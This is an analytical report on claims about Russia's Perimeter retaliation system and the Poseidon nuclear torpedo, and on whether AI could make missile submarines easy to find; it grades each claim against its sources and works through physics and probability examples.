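His testimony has some weaknesses. He is a single source, writing for fellow veterans about a project he led, so he has a reason to make it sound impressive. He ran the modernisation only until 2010, and it isn't clear how much he knows first-hand about the later trials. Still, automatic mode would be an odd thing to invent, and Podvig accepts that the option exists, but says it isn't entirely new, since the Soviet military had it in the 1980s and apparently left it unused.

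Khalin doesn't mention artificial intelligence in any of the remarks that journalists have quoted. The dates also make it less likely that the original design included a neural network, and more likely that by "automatic" he means fixed rules. The new component passed its tests two years before the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition that started the current AI boom. Neural networks existed before then, and engineers could have added one during the long trials, so the dates don't rule one out.

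Khodorkovsky and Podvig disagree about how much removing the officer would matter. Khodorkovsky calls the difference between the two modes "enormous", because a person can hesitate and check the information again. Podvig doubts that it matters much. The best evidence for Khodorkovsky's view is the mistaken preliminary command, which only one missile division acted on. However, the officers who ignored it had every reason to think that they were at peace. An officer in the bunker would be deciding after nuclear explosions and without contact with Moscow, and would have far less reason to doubt the order.

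### Did Russia bring Perimeter back?

Danwatch described the upgrade as a reactivation and wrote that military analysts had believed for decades that Object 1335 was dormant. The Sunday Times framed it similarly. Podvig replied that Russia could not have reactivated the system because it had never been off, and noted that the Dossier Center, whose story quotes him, had avoided calling the upgrade a reactivation.

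Podvig's main evidence is a chronology of the unit that runs the bunker, printed on a poster that the Dossier Center itself found in a photograph. The poster says construction "continues to the present day" under presidential decrees, but Podvig thinks the full chronology leaves no doubt that the facility has been operating for some time. He thinks the modernisation probably expanded what the facility can do, but sees no sign that its function has changed.

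Andreyev's statement that the facility went on combat duty in 2023 seems to contradict this, unless he meant the new control component, which could have entered service while the rest of the facility was already operating.

Reports of Perimeter's return are also suspiciously frequent. Griffin reported a reactivation in September 2017. After the Trump administration announced that it would leave a Cold War missile treaty, Peck wrote in *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* that the system "may be back and deadlier than ever". Headlines reported its return again in 2026. All three reports could be right only if the system had been switched off again after each of the first two.

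Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said in 2018 that Perimeter was still functioning effectively, according to Life.ru. Officials would have an incentive to say so even if it weren't true, because a retaliation system known to be broken wouldn't deter an attack. But Ryabkov's remark is consistent with the poster and with the Rocket Forces commander's statement in 2011 that Perimeter was on duty. It therefore seems more likely that Russia upgraded a system it already had.

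### Why rebuild the bunker?

Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear specialist at Stanford University, told the investigators he thought Russia was worried about growing American capabilities. This explanation works whether or not Perimeter had been dormant. He told Danwatch that the Russians were "probably putting the Dead Hand back into operation", but he also spoke of a large-scale modernisation. In BlackSeaNews' account, he added that the Kremlin regards the bunker as a stabilising element that gives its leaders more confidence and more time. He said they were building it because they felt insecure, not because they were cartoon villains, and that they particularly feared the United States could do to Putin what it had done to Iran's leader.

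Yesina also quotes Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at a Norwegian military academy, as saying that Russia is protecting the site from every kind of attack at a time when the United States has used bunker-busting bombs in Iran.

The American bunker-buster strikes on Iran in June 2025 may explain why the upgrade looks so important to Russia now, but they can't explain why the work began. Putin had reportedly ordered the new control component twenty years earlier, and the large purchases of building materials started in 2018. A more general fear of decapitation, the same fear that led to Perimeter's creation, fits the dates better.

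Podvig objects even to calling this paranoia. He thinks any nuclear state needs a command system that can survive an attack, so maintaining one is normal. He and Lewis both describe a defensive project, and neither explanation requires AI. A deeper and better-protected bunker would give Russia's leaders more confidence that they could retaliate, even if its computers ran the same rules as in 1985.

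Official statements have not settled the matter. NV reports that the Kremlin did not answer the investigators' questions. No Russian official seems to have confirmed or denied the AI claim since. The government owns *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, but an unsourced line in a news article is not a government statement. The closest thing to one is still Ryabkov's 2018 comment that the people responsible for Perimeter take changing circumstances into account in how they run it, which could refer to new software or to routine equipment replacement.

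### How strong is the evidence for each claim?

In the table, "documented" means records or images made for another purpose support the claim. "Supported by testimony" means the claim rests on the account of someone who worked on the system or held a relevant post. "Only asserted" means the claim has neither kind of support.

| Claim | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Russia carried out major building work at Object 1335 between 2018 and 2024 | Documented | Procurement records and satellite images (Danwatch; NV) |
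| Object 1335 is a reserve command post for the Strategic Rocket Forces | Documented | The unit's own chronology (Podvig) |
| Perimeter's new control component is in the bunker | Supported by testimony | Khalin (BlackSeaNews) |
| The upgraded facility went on combat duty in 2023 | Supported by testimony | Andreyev (The Insider) |
| The system can run in automatic mode | Supported by testimony | Khalin; Podvig agrees and dates the option to the 1980s |
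| Russia normally keeps it in automatic mode | Only asserted | Commentators in Life.ru; Khalin described only a capability |
| Russia shut Perimeter down and later revived it | Only asserted | Headlines since 2017; the unit's chronology and Ryabkov's statement count against it |
| A computer orders retaliation within 45 seconds | Only asserted | Kazulsky, speaking of the late 1990s, with no stated role in the project |
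| Artificial intelligence directs Perimeter | Only asserted | Matviychuk and an unsourced sentence in Life.ru; another in Yesina |

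## What can the submarines and underwater weapons described as AI-based do?

Writers use "AI submarine" for at least three things: crewed submarines with software that advises the crew, uncrewed underwater vehicles that do jobs such as surveillance or minelaying, and nuclear weapons that navigate to a target on their own. The best-known weapon of the third kind is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo longer than a city bus. Russia has one submarine that can carry Poseidon and is testing another, but had not put the weapon on combat duty by late 2026. Poseidon has to travel without a human pilot, but there is no public evidence that it uses machine learning, and engineers could build it without machine learning.

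A crewed submarine navigates and detects enemies mostly by sound, so an obvious use for AI on board is to sort sonar recordings and suggest what made each noise. Similar software could help people hunt for submarines. In 2018 the *South China Morning Post* reported, citing an unnamed researcher, that China planned to give its nuclear submarine commanders an AI assistant to help them assess situations. Officers would still decide whether to fire, so the main worry would be that they trust the software too much (automation bias).

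An uncrewed vessel isn't necessarily autonomous. According to StrategyPage's *Russia* (2026), the Russian navy's attack drones include craft that an operator steers by watching a camera feed. This works on the surface, where radio signals travel well. A vehicle deep underwater can't send live video across an ocean, so it has to do much more by itself.

### What is Poseidon supposed to be?

The idea of a giant thermonuclear torpedo dates from the 1950s, when its supporters saw it as an alternative to sending heavy warheads by missile, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.com. Poseidon first appeared in public in 2015 through a "leak", a word that Army Recognition's *Russia Claims Successful Launch of Poseidon Nuclear Submarine Drone* puts in quotation marks. Vladimir Putin officially presented it in 2018.

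A submarine would release the weapon, which would then start a small reactor, cross an ocean and explode near a port or a group of warships. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) describes it as a second-strike weapon. Some writers say it can travel at 100 knots, but *Russia’s New Nuclear Torpedo-Carrying Submarine Has Been Launched* (Newdick, 2025) describes that figure as probably exaggerated. The other published figures are Russian claims or outside estimates, and Russia has released no data for checking the weapon's performance.

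| Feature | Published figure | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 20 m, or 24 m | Newdick and ifeng.com; Nilsen |
| Diameter | About 2 m | ifeng.com; Newdick has slightly less |
| Weight | 110 tons | Newdick |
| Top speed | 60 to 70 knots | ifeng.com |
| Range | 10,000 km | Nilsen |
| Maximum depth | About 1,000 m | Nilsen; Army Recognition |
| Warhead | 2 to 100 megatons | Russian outlets and tabloids; Army Recognition favours the low end |

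These figures are hard to reconcile. A cylinder 20 metres long and 2 metres wide has a volume of about 63 cubic metres, so it displaces about 64 tonnes of seawater. Even at 24 metres long, it would displace only about 77 tonnes. A weapon weighing 110 tons would therefore sink unless it kept moving fast enough to generate lift. But Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert quoted by ifeng.com, says that Poseidon can wait motionless in the ocean until it receives a signal. Either some of the figures are wrong or it would have to wait on the seabed.

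The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so travelling at 70 knots takes nearly 13 times as much power as travelling at 30 knots. The vehicle would also be much noisier at the higher speed. For both reasons, a weapon like Poseidon would probably cruise slowly and sprint, if at all, only near the end.

Boltenkov also says that the explosion would send a tsunami over an enemy's coast. Army Recognition rejects the most extreme version of this claim, a skyscraper-high wave that crosses an ocean, because the energy of an underwater explosion spreads out and the shape of the seabed limits the wave. The American Baker test at Bikini Atoll, a 23-kiloton underwater explosion, showed that such a blast can badly contaminate its surroundings and damage ships in confined water. A multi-megaton explosion close to shore would devastate a port and could leave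 it unusable for years.

### What did Russia test in October 2025?

On 29 October 2025 Putin said that Russia had tested Poseidon the day before. He said that for the first time it had both left a submarine using its launch engine and started its reactor, on which it ran for "a certain amount of time". He added that nothing could intercept it.

Putin gives no distance, duration or location in the statement that Army Recognition translates. Newdick nevertheless describes a long-range test. *Russia launches submarine Khabarovsk made for robotic systems*, by Barton and Plunkett, describes a separation trial, in which a weapon leaves the submarine that carries it. Putin claimed more than a separation trial, but his words would fit a reactor run of either ten minutes or ten days.

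There is no independent public evidence for the test, and Russia released no instrument readings or pictures of it. Army Recognition still considers a test of the propulsion system plausible. Starting a reactor in a vehicle that has just left a submarine would be an engineering achievement, but it would not show that Poseidon can find a harbour thousands of kilometres away, stay quiet, receive orders at depth or carry a large warhead safely.

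### Which submarines carry it?

The evidence for the submarines is better. The first, *Belgorod*, a converted missile submarine, entered service in 2022. It can reportedly carry six Poseidons, and the navy also seems to use it as a mother ship for deep-sea vehicles. *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine designed around Poseidon from the start, left its construction hall in Severodvinsk on 1 November 2025.

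Russia's defence ministry announced the launch of *Khabarovsk* and released pictures of only the stern. Commercial satellite images independently confirm that the boat exists. Barton and Plunkett used them to estimate its length at about 136 metres, while Newdick, writing at about the same time, gives about 370 feet (113 metres). A tarpaulin covered the bow. Satellite images can't show how many Poseidons fit inside, so the usual figure of six is an estimate.

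The ministry said the boat's underwater weapons would include "robotic systems of various types". Some of the talk about AI submarines may come from this statement, but it mentions neither AI nor Poseidon. A robotic system, such as a factory robot that repeats one programmed movement, can work without AI.

Construction began in July 2014, and the navy had expected to receive the boat in 2020. Russian military blogs reported that it went to sea on 17 August 2026, and Nilsen's article includes a photograph from social media. Neither the shipyard nor Russian state media had published official information about the voyage. Two days later the Russian state news site Vesti.ru reported it, citing *Military Watch Magazine*, a foreign publication. Readers abroad could easily mistake this repetition of a foreign report for Russian confirmation.

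Russia may build more Poseidon carriers. Nilsen says that work on a second boat, *Orenburg*, began in 2025 and that a third is planned. Putin said in November 2026 that 11 submarines were under construction, which the radio station Govorit Moskva lists as two Borei-A missile submarines, five Yasen-M attack submarines and four diesel-electric boats. These add up to 11 without *Khabarovsk* or *Orenburg*. Putin may have left out the secret boats. Alternatively, one of the five Yasen-M boats may be a Poseidon carrier, since Newdick mentions reports that the next carrier will use a modified Yasen hull.

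### Is Poseidon on combat duty?

Poseidon is almost certainly not yet on combat duty. On 26 July 2026, Putin said that the project was in its final stage and that Russia was "moving towards" putting the weapon on combat duty, Vesti.ru reported. The same day, Admiral Alexander Moiseyev, the head of the navy, said that a submarine able to carry Poseidon was already in service, according to Xinhua's *Russian navy expands unmanned capabilities* (2026). He presumably meant *Belgorod*.

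The next day InoSMI, a Russian site that translates foreign articles, published a piece from *Military Watch Magazine* under a headline announcing that the new nuclear drone had gone on combat duty. The site's other title for the piece refers only to the submarines that carry the drone, so the headline turned a statement about a submarine into one about the weapon.

By late October, Russian experts cited by ifeng.com thought the tests were continuing, probably from *Belgorod*. They expected the navy to receive *Khabarovsk* within one or two years and the first Poseidons to begin duty at sea before 2030. Sputnik reported that Vladimir Maltsev, head of a Russian movement that supports the fleet, told a maritime forum that *Khabarovsk* would join the navy soon. The experts' estimate seems safer than his because the boat is already about six years late.

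### Could Poseidon steer itself without AI?

Poseidon would need to determine its position, avoid obstacles and run a reactor, all without a crew. Engineers solved versions of each problem decades before the current AI boom.

Satellite navigation doesn't work deep underwater because seawater absorbs the signals. A submerged vehicle instead uses inertial navigation, in which instruments measure every turn and change of speed, and a computer adds them up to estimate the position. Small errors build up. Army Recognition calculates that a journey of 3,300 nautical miles from the Norwegian Sea to the US East Coast would take 110 hours at 30 knots. If the estimate drifted by one nautical mile a day, an invented but reasonable figure, the weapon would arrive with an error of about 4.6 nautical miles, or 8.5 kilometres.

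That might be good enough for a multi-megaton warhead aimed at a large port, but not for steering through a narrow channel. The vehicle could correct its position by measuring seabed depth with sonar and comparing it with a stored map. A fixed procedure is enough to find the best match. American cruise missiles in the 1980s did much the same over land, using radar and a map of ground heights.

Obstacle avoidance can be just as simple. Forward-facing sonar sends out a pulse, and if an echo comes back from closer than a set distance, the vehicle turns or climbs. There is little to hit 1,000 metres down in the middle of an ocean, but shallow coastal water often has wrecks, ships and nets. Machine learning could help there, for example by telling a net from a shoal of fish. A weapon can find a moving target without machine learning. In 1943 the US Navy began using an air-dropped torpedo that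 steered towards submarines by comparing how loud their propellers were at four underwater microphones.

Controlling a reactor mostly means keeping its temperature and power within limits, which a thermostat-like system can do. From the 1970s the Soviet Union operated uncrewed radar satellites powered by small reactors. A reactor can therefore run unattended, though not necessarily safely. In 1978 one of the satellites fell on northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris.

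Russia may still use machine learning in Poseidon. When a smaller Russian underwater vehicle, Vityaz-D, reached the bottom of the Mariana Trench in 2020, the state news agency TASS reported that its control system had elements of artificial intelligence that helped it get around obstacles. A similar description of Poseidon could be true even if the AI only helped it avoid obstacles.

Whatever kind of software Poseidon runs, people would choose its target and order its launch. It would then operate automatically.

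### Why would it be hard to call back?

Seawater weakens radio waves quickly. At depth *d*, a signal has about e^(−*d*/*δ*) of its strength just below the surface, where *δ* is a distance that depends on the frequency. For very low frequency radio at 20 kilohertz, *δ* is about 1.8 metres, so only 0.4 per cent of the strength is left at 10 metres. Russia reportedly has a transmitter on the Kola Peninsula that works at 82 hertz, where *δ* is about 28 metres. About 3 per cent of that signal's strength is left at 100 metres, but less than a quadrillionth at 1,000 metres. Such low frequencies also carry very little information, perhaps a few characters in several minutes.

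Poseidon would therefore have to come up to receive radio signals, or trail a long antenna or a buoy, which would make it easier to find. Sound travels much further through water than radio does, but takes almost an hour to cover 5,000 kilometres, and an enemy can hear it too.

If the weapon travels at 30 knots and rises to listen every 12 hours, it covers 360 nautical miles between listening periods, and an order to turn back may arrive up to 12 hours late. An order sent after the last listening period has no effect. Listening more often would reduce the delay but increase the chance of detection.

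The designers must also decide what the weapon should do when it receives no signal. If it turns back, an enemy can stop it by destroying the transmitters, which is likely to happen in a nuclear war. If it carries on, a broken transmitter could prevent a recall that its own government wants. Soviet planners rejected the stop-order version of Perimeter because of this second risk. An enemy could also steal or imitate a recall code.

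Ordinary nuclear missiles can't be recalled, but they arrive within about half an hour. In Army Recognition's example, Poseidon would travel for 66 hours even at 50 knots. Russia has not explained publicly whether or how it could recall one. If it can't, a nuclear weapon could still be heading for a port on the third day of a war, even if the two governments had agreed to a ceasefire on the first.

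The same physics complicates Boltenkov's version, in which the weapon waits in the ocean for a signal. A Poseidon lying at 1,000 metres would be well hidden but would need a cable or an acoustic signal to receive the order to start. Keeping it aboard a submarine until the government decides to use it would avoid much of the problem, because the crew could receive the order and check it.

### What else is Russia building?

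Most of Russia's uncrewed naval programme is smaller and more ordinary. Xinhua reports that the Northern Fleet formed the navy's first regiment of uncrewed systems on 1 July 2026, with two divisions of surface vessels and one of underwater vehicles. ("Division" here probably translates the Russian *divizion*, a unit smaller than a regiment.) Moiseyev, who announced the regiment, said the Pacific Fleet would get a second regiment in 2027 and that Russia was developing a 500-tonne uncrewed surface vessel to search for objects underwater.

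Putin said in July that Russia's uncrewed surface and underwater craft were working effectively in the combat zone, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti. He didn't say how much they did by themselves. The underwater vehicles that Russia is delivering include Klavesin-2R-PM and Vityaz-D, according to StrategyPage.

Three sets of official remarks in November 2026 show how little can be learned about AI from such statements. On 27 November Putin visited the Sevmash shipyard in Severodvinsk for a ceremony aboard the new attack submarine *Perm* and held a meeting on the submarine fleet. He promised to build up the fleet's combat potential "systematically", RIA Novosti reported, and called for faster use of new technology in shipbuilding, according to Vedomosti. That technology could equally be AI or an improved manufacturing method, such as better welding.

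According to RIA Novosti, Putin's aide Alexei Dyumin said the same day that the president's instructions include developing uncrewed platforms for strike, reconnaissance, search and rescue, and mine warfare. On 28 November, Moiseyev told a journalist, according to RIA Novosti, that a naval robotic system was either part of a ship's own weapons or a system that acts "independently" or as part of a naval group. Neither man mentioned artificial intelligence. "Independently" could mean that the vehicle follows a programmed route, or simply that it doesn't belong to a particular ship.

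A bill introduced in the Russian parliament that day is more explicit. It would have the Krylov centre, a shipbuilding research institute in St Petersburg, develop technologies for new weapons, including AI-powered naval robotic systems. Putin would appoint the centre's scientific director. The Insider's *Russia to task St. Petersburg shipbuilding center with developing AI-powered naval drones* (2026) notes that neither the December 2025 decree setting up the reorganised centre nor the centre's August 2026 announcement mentioned AI, marine robotics or weapons.

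The bill is good evidence that the Russian government wants naval weapons with AI, but weak evidence that Russia already has them, since a government doesn't usually assign a research centre to develop weapons that are already finished. The provisions that The Insider lists don't mention Poseidon or nuclear weapons.

### How do other countries' vehicles compare?

North Korea's Haeil is, on paper, the closest equivalent to Poseidon. In March 2023 North Korean state media announced that the "underwater nuclear attack drone" had travelled for 59 hours and 12 minutes at depths of 80 to 150 metres before setting off a test warhead. They said it had followed an oval and figure-of-eight course, which a vehicle could do using pre-programmed turns. The next month, state media claimed that a second version had covered 1,000 kilometres in just over 71 hours, an average of less than 8 knots. South Korea's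 military said the claims might be exaggerated or fabricated, though it saw signs that the North was developing such a vehicle.

China has been more open about having large uncrewed submarines than about what they do. It showed one in a Beijing parade in 2019 and larger ones in September 2025, all on trucks. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton has also identified two craft in satellite images that are about 40 metres long, close to the size of a small crewed submarine. The images show that China is building at a scale few other countries have tried, but they can't show how the craft navigate or whether they carry weapons.

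Boeing's Orca is about 26 metres long with its payload section, and the US Navy wants it mainly for laying mines. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found the project at least three years late and 64 per cent over its original cost estimate. Australia moved faster with Ghost Shark, which it developed with the American company Anduril, and in September 2025 it ordered dozens of them for A$1.7 billion. Anduril advertises AI in the software that runs its vehicles, so Ghost Shark, which has no nuclear role, has a better claim to the label "AI submarine" than Poseidon does.

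| Vehicle | Status | Armament | Autonomy shown in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poseidon (Russia) | Still in testing in late 2026 | Nuclear | A reactor-powered run of unknown length, by Putin's account |
| Haeil (North Korea) | Tests announced in 2023 and 2024 | Nuclear, according to North Korea | Long runs on a set course, unconfirmed |
| Large uncrewed submarines (China) | Several types on parade or in satellite images by 2025 | Unconfirmed; analysts expect mines or torpedoes | None in any detail |
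| Orca (United States) | Navy received a test vehicle in December 2023 | Conventional mines planned | Boeing says an earlier prototype travelled hundreds of nautical miles by itself |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | Production order in September 2025 | Conventional strike role; weapons undisclosed | Sea trials, with few published results |

The two nuclear vehicles have the least evidence behind them, partly because governments keep nuclear weapons secret. Another reason is that Russia and North Korea want other countries to believe the weapons work, so they have little reason to publish a failed test.

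### Does Poseidon add to deterrence, or mainly send a signal?

Army Recognition considers Poseidon a niche deterrent and a powerful psychological tool. Two or three submarines with a few weapons each would add little to the hundreds of warheads on Russia's missiles, and Russia would have to maintain the submarines, their crews and several small reactors. Russian politicians have used Poseidon as a threat. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, said in July 2026 that it was the best way to make life in Britain as difficult as possible, according to Vesti.ru.

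Newdick takes the military purpose more seriously, arguing that Poseidon could retaliate if a surprise attack destroyed Russia's other nuclear forces, that it could approach from unexpected directions, and that NATO would have to divert ships and aircraft to follow the submarines that carry it. Russia's construction work also suggests that it wanted more than publicity, because the work began early and would be unusually expensive for a bluff. Russia started building *Khabarovsk* in 2014, before the supposed leak and four years before Putin's speech, and has since built a support facility in Severodvinsk and started another for the Pacific Fleet.

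Poseidon adds more to Russia's ability to retaliate the more likely Russia's other forces are to fail. Suppose those forces have a 99 per cent chance of being able to retaliate, and Poseidon would work half the time when they could not. Poseidon then raises the overall chance of retaliation to 99.5 per cent, which is unlikely to change an attacker's mind. If an effective American missile defence cut the other forces' chance to 80 per cent, Poseidon would raise the overall chance to 90 per cent. The weapon might therefore appeal to a government that fears such a defence, even if it adds little today.

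The calculation is too generous in assuming that Poseidon fails independently of the other weapons. A missile shield can't stop it because it travels underwater, but a surprise attack that destroys other submarines in port can also sink its carriers. Like other submarine weapons, it also needs a launch order, which a decapitation strike might prevent.

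## Could AI make missile submarines easy to find?

AI already helps navies hunt submarines, but it is unlikely to make ballistic-missile submarines in the open ocean easy to find within the next decade or two. The best-known claim to the contrary, that a Chinese system can detect 95 per cent of even the quietest submarines, is based on computer simulations. The question matters because hidden submarines let a government wait before retaliating.

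### How do navies find a submarine?

Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller without giving away the listener. A single set of microphones usually shows only the direction of the sound, so the listener has to manoeuvre, or combine bearings with another listener, to work out the distance.

How far away a submarine can be heard depends heavily on its speed. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites a Chinese naval study of how well American equipment could hear Chinese submarines near the Miyako Strait, which is about 250 kilometres wide. Microphones towed behind a ship would hear a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at up to 49. A long array on the seabed would do better, at 5 to 63 kilometres for a slow submarine. Missile submarines on patrol move slowly. They are so quiet that a British one and a French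 one collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can find a silent submarine. However, the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the sonar can detect the submarine, which gives it time to leave. Navies can partly solve this by placing the receivers away from the sound source, since the submarine can't hear a receiver.

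A steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and aircraft can detect the distortion from about a kilometre away. The distortion shrinks with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range requires a sensor eight times as sensitive. Some developers of quantum sensors claim a range of 6 kilometres, which would require about 200 times the sensitivity.

A moving submarine leaves a wake that can disturb the sea surface enough for a radar satellite to detect. This method works best on fast, shallow submarines and poorly on slow, deep ones. Laser light from above can penetrate a short way into the water, but not through thick cloud, and clouds cover 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the Taiwan Strait.

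Because most of these ranges are short, navies want large numbers of cheap sensors. *AI company Helsing unveils swarming underwater surveillance drones* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) reports that Helsing, a European defence company, has designed underwater drones that work in swarms, with an AI tool called Lura to process their data. China plans a more ambitious network, with five layers from the seabed to space. *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* (Graham and Singer) calls it an "invisible net".

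### What does machine learning add?

The most obvious use of AI is sorting weak signals, for example to tell a submarine's propeller from a trawler's. In July 2026 the US Navy tried this near Hawaii with SensorMAX, a system made by Lockheed Martin. Helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating microphones that radio back what they pick up, and the software helped the crews identify targets. When the system encountered a new sound, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the model and sent the helicopter an update.

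According to *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026), Lockheed estimates that retraining takes under five minutes and that a crew can monitor eight buoy feeds at once, twice as many as before. These figures measure how fast the crew can work, not whether the system can detect a submarine from further away or how often it mistakes something else for one.

Software can also combine data from different sensors. A faint sound is stronger evidence of a submarine if a magnetic sensor detects something in the same place. Combining the raw recordings reveals weaker targets than analyzing each sensor's data separately and combining the results, but it requires sending far more data, which is difficult underwater.

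A third use is planning the search. After each failed attempt, a program can update its estimate of where the submarine might be and suggest where to drop the next buoy. Mathematicians developed such methods during the Second World War. Machine learning might improve on these methods when the submarine is trying to escape and its behaviour is hard to put in a formula.

AI seems to have improved submarine detection only modestly so far. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection. He calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

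Neural networks still do worse when the signal is faint compared with the background, as Stefanick points out. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can also vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, so a model trained on July recordings might do badly in January. A navy can record all year in its own waters, but would struggle to do so off an enemy's coast. AI may therefore help a country protect its own missile submarines more than it helps find another country's.

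### Where does the 95 per cent figure come from?

Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, led the study, which the Chinese journal *Electronics Optics & Control* published in August 2025. The *South China Morning Post* brought it to wider attention the next month. In its article *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, Chen wrote that only one submarine in 20 would be likely to escape "detection and attack".

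DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports a different measure, saying the system located its target in about 95 per cent of computer simulations. Locating a submarine is only part of attacking it, so this figure and the 5 per cent survival figure can't both be plain detection rates. Army Recognition's *China claims artificial intelligence breakthrough threatening the stealth of US nuclear submarines* also traces the survival figure to simulations. None of these accounts describes a sea trial.

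In a simulation, the designers decide how noisy the water is and which evasive tactics the submarine uses. The system reportedly coped with zigzags and decoys, but only those programmed into the simulation. Helicopters also often search an area where another sensor has already detected something. If the simulated hunts started this way, as would be natural for a helicopter institute, a 95 per cent success rate would be little evidence that the system could find a submarine in a whole ocean.

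Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College, speaking for himself, told DW that AI could make submarine hunting more successful, but that a fully networked AI system seemed optimistic for now. DW also raised the possibility of psychological warfare, and there is some basis for this suspicion. *China's Submarine Industrial Base* (Kirchberger, 2023) found that Beijing advertises weapons breakthroughs, keeps the technical details secret and routinely uses disinformation about its progress. But Meng's team may have been honest, since a headline can mislead by presenting the results of a sound simulation as a claim about real submarines.

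### What would a 95 per cent detector find?

Suppose one submarine is hiding in an area that a navy has divided into 10,000 cells. The navy's detector raises an alarm 95 per cent of the time when it checks the submarine's cell and 1 per cent of the time when it checks an empty one. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem.

| Type of cell | Number | Chance of an alarm | Expected alarms |
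|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the submarine | 1 | 95% | 0.95 |
| Empty | 9,999 | 1% | 99.99 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 100.94 |

Only 0.95 of the 100.94 expected alarms are real, or about one in 106. The detector is good, but it checks so many empty cells that even a low error rate produces about 100 false alarms. If an aircraft took two hours to check each alarm, it would need more than eight days to check them all. A submarine moving at 5 knots could travel about 1,000 nautical miles in that time.

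Checking each contact again reduces false alarms better than making the detector less sensitive, which would cause the navy to miss the submarine more often. If the second test is just as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about one false contact remains and the chance that a given contact is real rises to 47 per cent. A third such test raises it to nearly 99 per cent. If AI makes repeated checks easy, false alarms become much less of an obstacle.

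The weak point is the assumption that the tests are independent. A wreck mistaken for a submarine in the first test may be mistaken for one in the second for the same reason, and the real submarine may have moved to another cell in the meantime. Decoys are designed to fool every test. The simplest kind plays a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

Software can learn to recognise decoys too. Asianet Newsable reports a separate Chinese study in which AI identified genuine targets with 92.2 per cent accuracy, even with torpedoes travelling at high speed among decoys. But if there were 20 decoys for each submarine, and the software were right 92.2 per cent of the time about both, only about 37 per cent of the objects it labelled as submarines would actually be submarines.

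### Why is a whole fleet harder to find than one boat?

Britain and France each have four missile submarines. If an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each boat in one country's fleet, the chance of finding all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent. That leaves about a 19 per cent chance that at least one escapes, and one boat can carry dozens of nuclear warheads.

Stefanick works through a larger example, in which ten American attack submarines hunt five Russian or Chinese missile submarines. His assumptions favour the hunters, who know each boat's patrol area, never have a false alarm, always detect a submarine that comes within 10 kilometres, and face no interference. If the five boats stayed still, a complete search would take *T* = 63 days. Because they move, a boat can enter an area already searched, and the chance of having found it after *t* days is roughly 1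 − e^(−*t*/*T*).

This chance reaches 95 per cent after about 180 days. The probability of having found all five boats is only about 10 per cent after 60 days and 77 per cent after about 180. The ten hunters would be a fifth of the 50 attack submarines the American navy had in 2022, and the navy would need them for other jobs in a war. American missile submarines patrol areas about ten times as large, so finding them would take roughly ten times as long.

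An attacker who wants to prevent retaliation has to find every missile submarine and keep track of them all at the same time, because sinking one would warn the rest. If the attacker loses contact with a submarine moving at 5 knots, 12 hours later it could be anywhere within 60 nautical miles. That circle covers about 39,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of Switzerland, and its area grows with the square of the time since contact was lost.

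Tracking software links successive contacts into possible paths. False contacts can also form believable paths, and above a certain density of them the software can lose the real submarine even with unlimited computing power. Better AI could raise that limit for a particular sensor network, but it couldn't recover information the sensors never collected.

The alternative is to follow each boat from port. American submarines did this to Soviet ones in the Cold War, when the American boats were much quieter, but that advantage has shrunk. DW says that China's missile submarines are easy to locate in the shallow water near their bases, but a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that they were not loud enough to find with high certainty once a crisis had begun.

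Drones could in theory take over the job of trailing a submarine, but their batteries run down, so each would have to hand the job to another. Stefanick calculates that if drones could signal to each other over 10 kilometres, covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 of them, plus more in transit or under repair. A signal loud enough to carry that far might also alert the submarine.

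### Could the ocean become transparent anyway?

The idea that technology will make the sea "transparent" predates the current AI boom in submarine hunting. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), from the Australian National University, concluded that missile submarines' advantages were likely to disappear over about 30 years. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, argued in 2025 that AI, drones, satellite radar and quantum sensors would together stop submarines from moving unseen. The combination matters to his argument because a submarine that avoids one kind of sensor might still set off another.

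The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* questions whether navies can afford to keep submarines permanently ahead of quickly improving uncrewed vessels.

One objection is that a sensor network would have the same trouble communicating underwater as Poseidon. Bruce Jones and David Victor argue in Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) that underwater physics sharply limits AI-driven "kill webs" of connected devices. Jones also told O'Connor, in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (2026), that physics limits "how far, how fast, and how much" anyone can communicate with a distant underwater drone. Jones and Stefanick both work with Brookings, and Stefanick thanks Jones for ideas, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately.

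The two sides are partly talking about different places. Sensors work best in narrow seas near home, where cables can bring the data ashore. Erickson (2026) writes in *Statement for the Record* that China is building layered detection inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, but that its abilities are much weaker beyond it. Horowitz (2026), in *Testimony Prepared for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, likewise sees a growing challenge from Chinese undersea drones, especially in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait. American missile submarines can stay far from such places. China's detection network mostly threatens the attack submarines that would hunt its missile submarines, so it could make China's second strike more secure.

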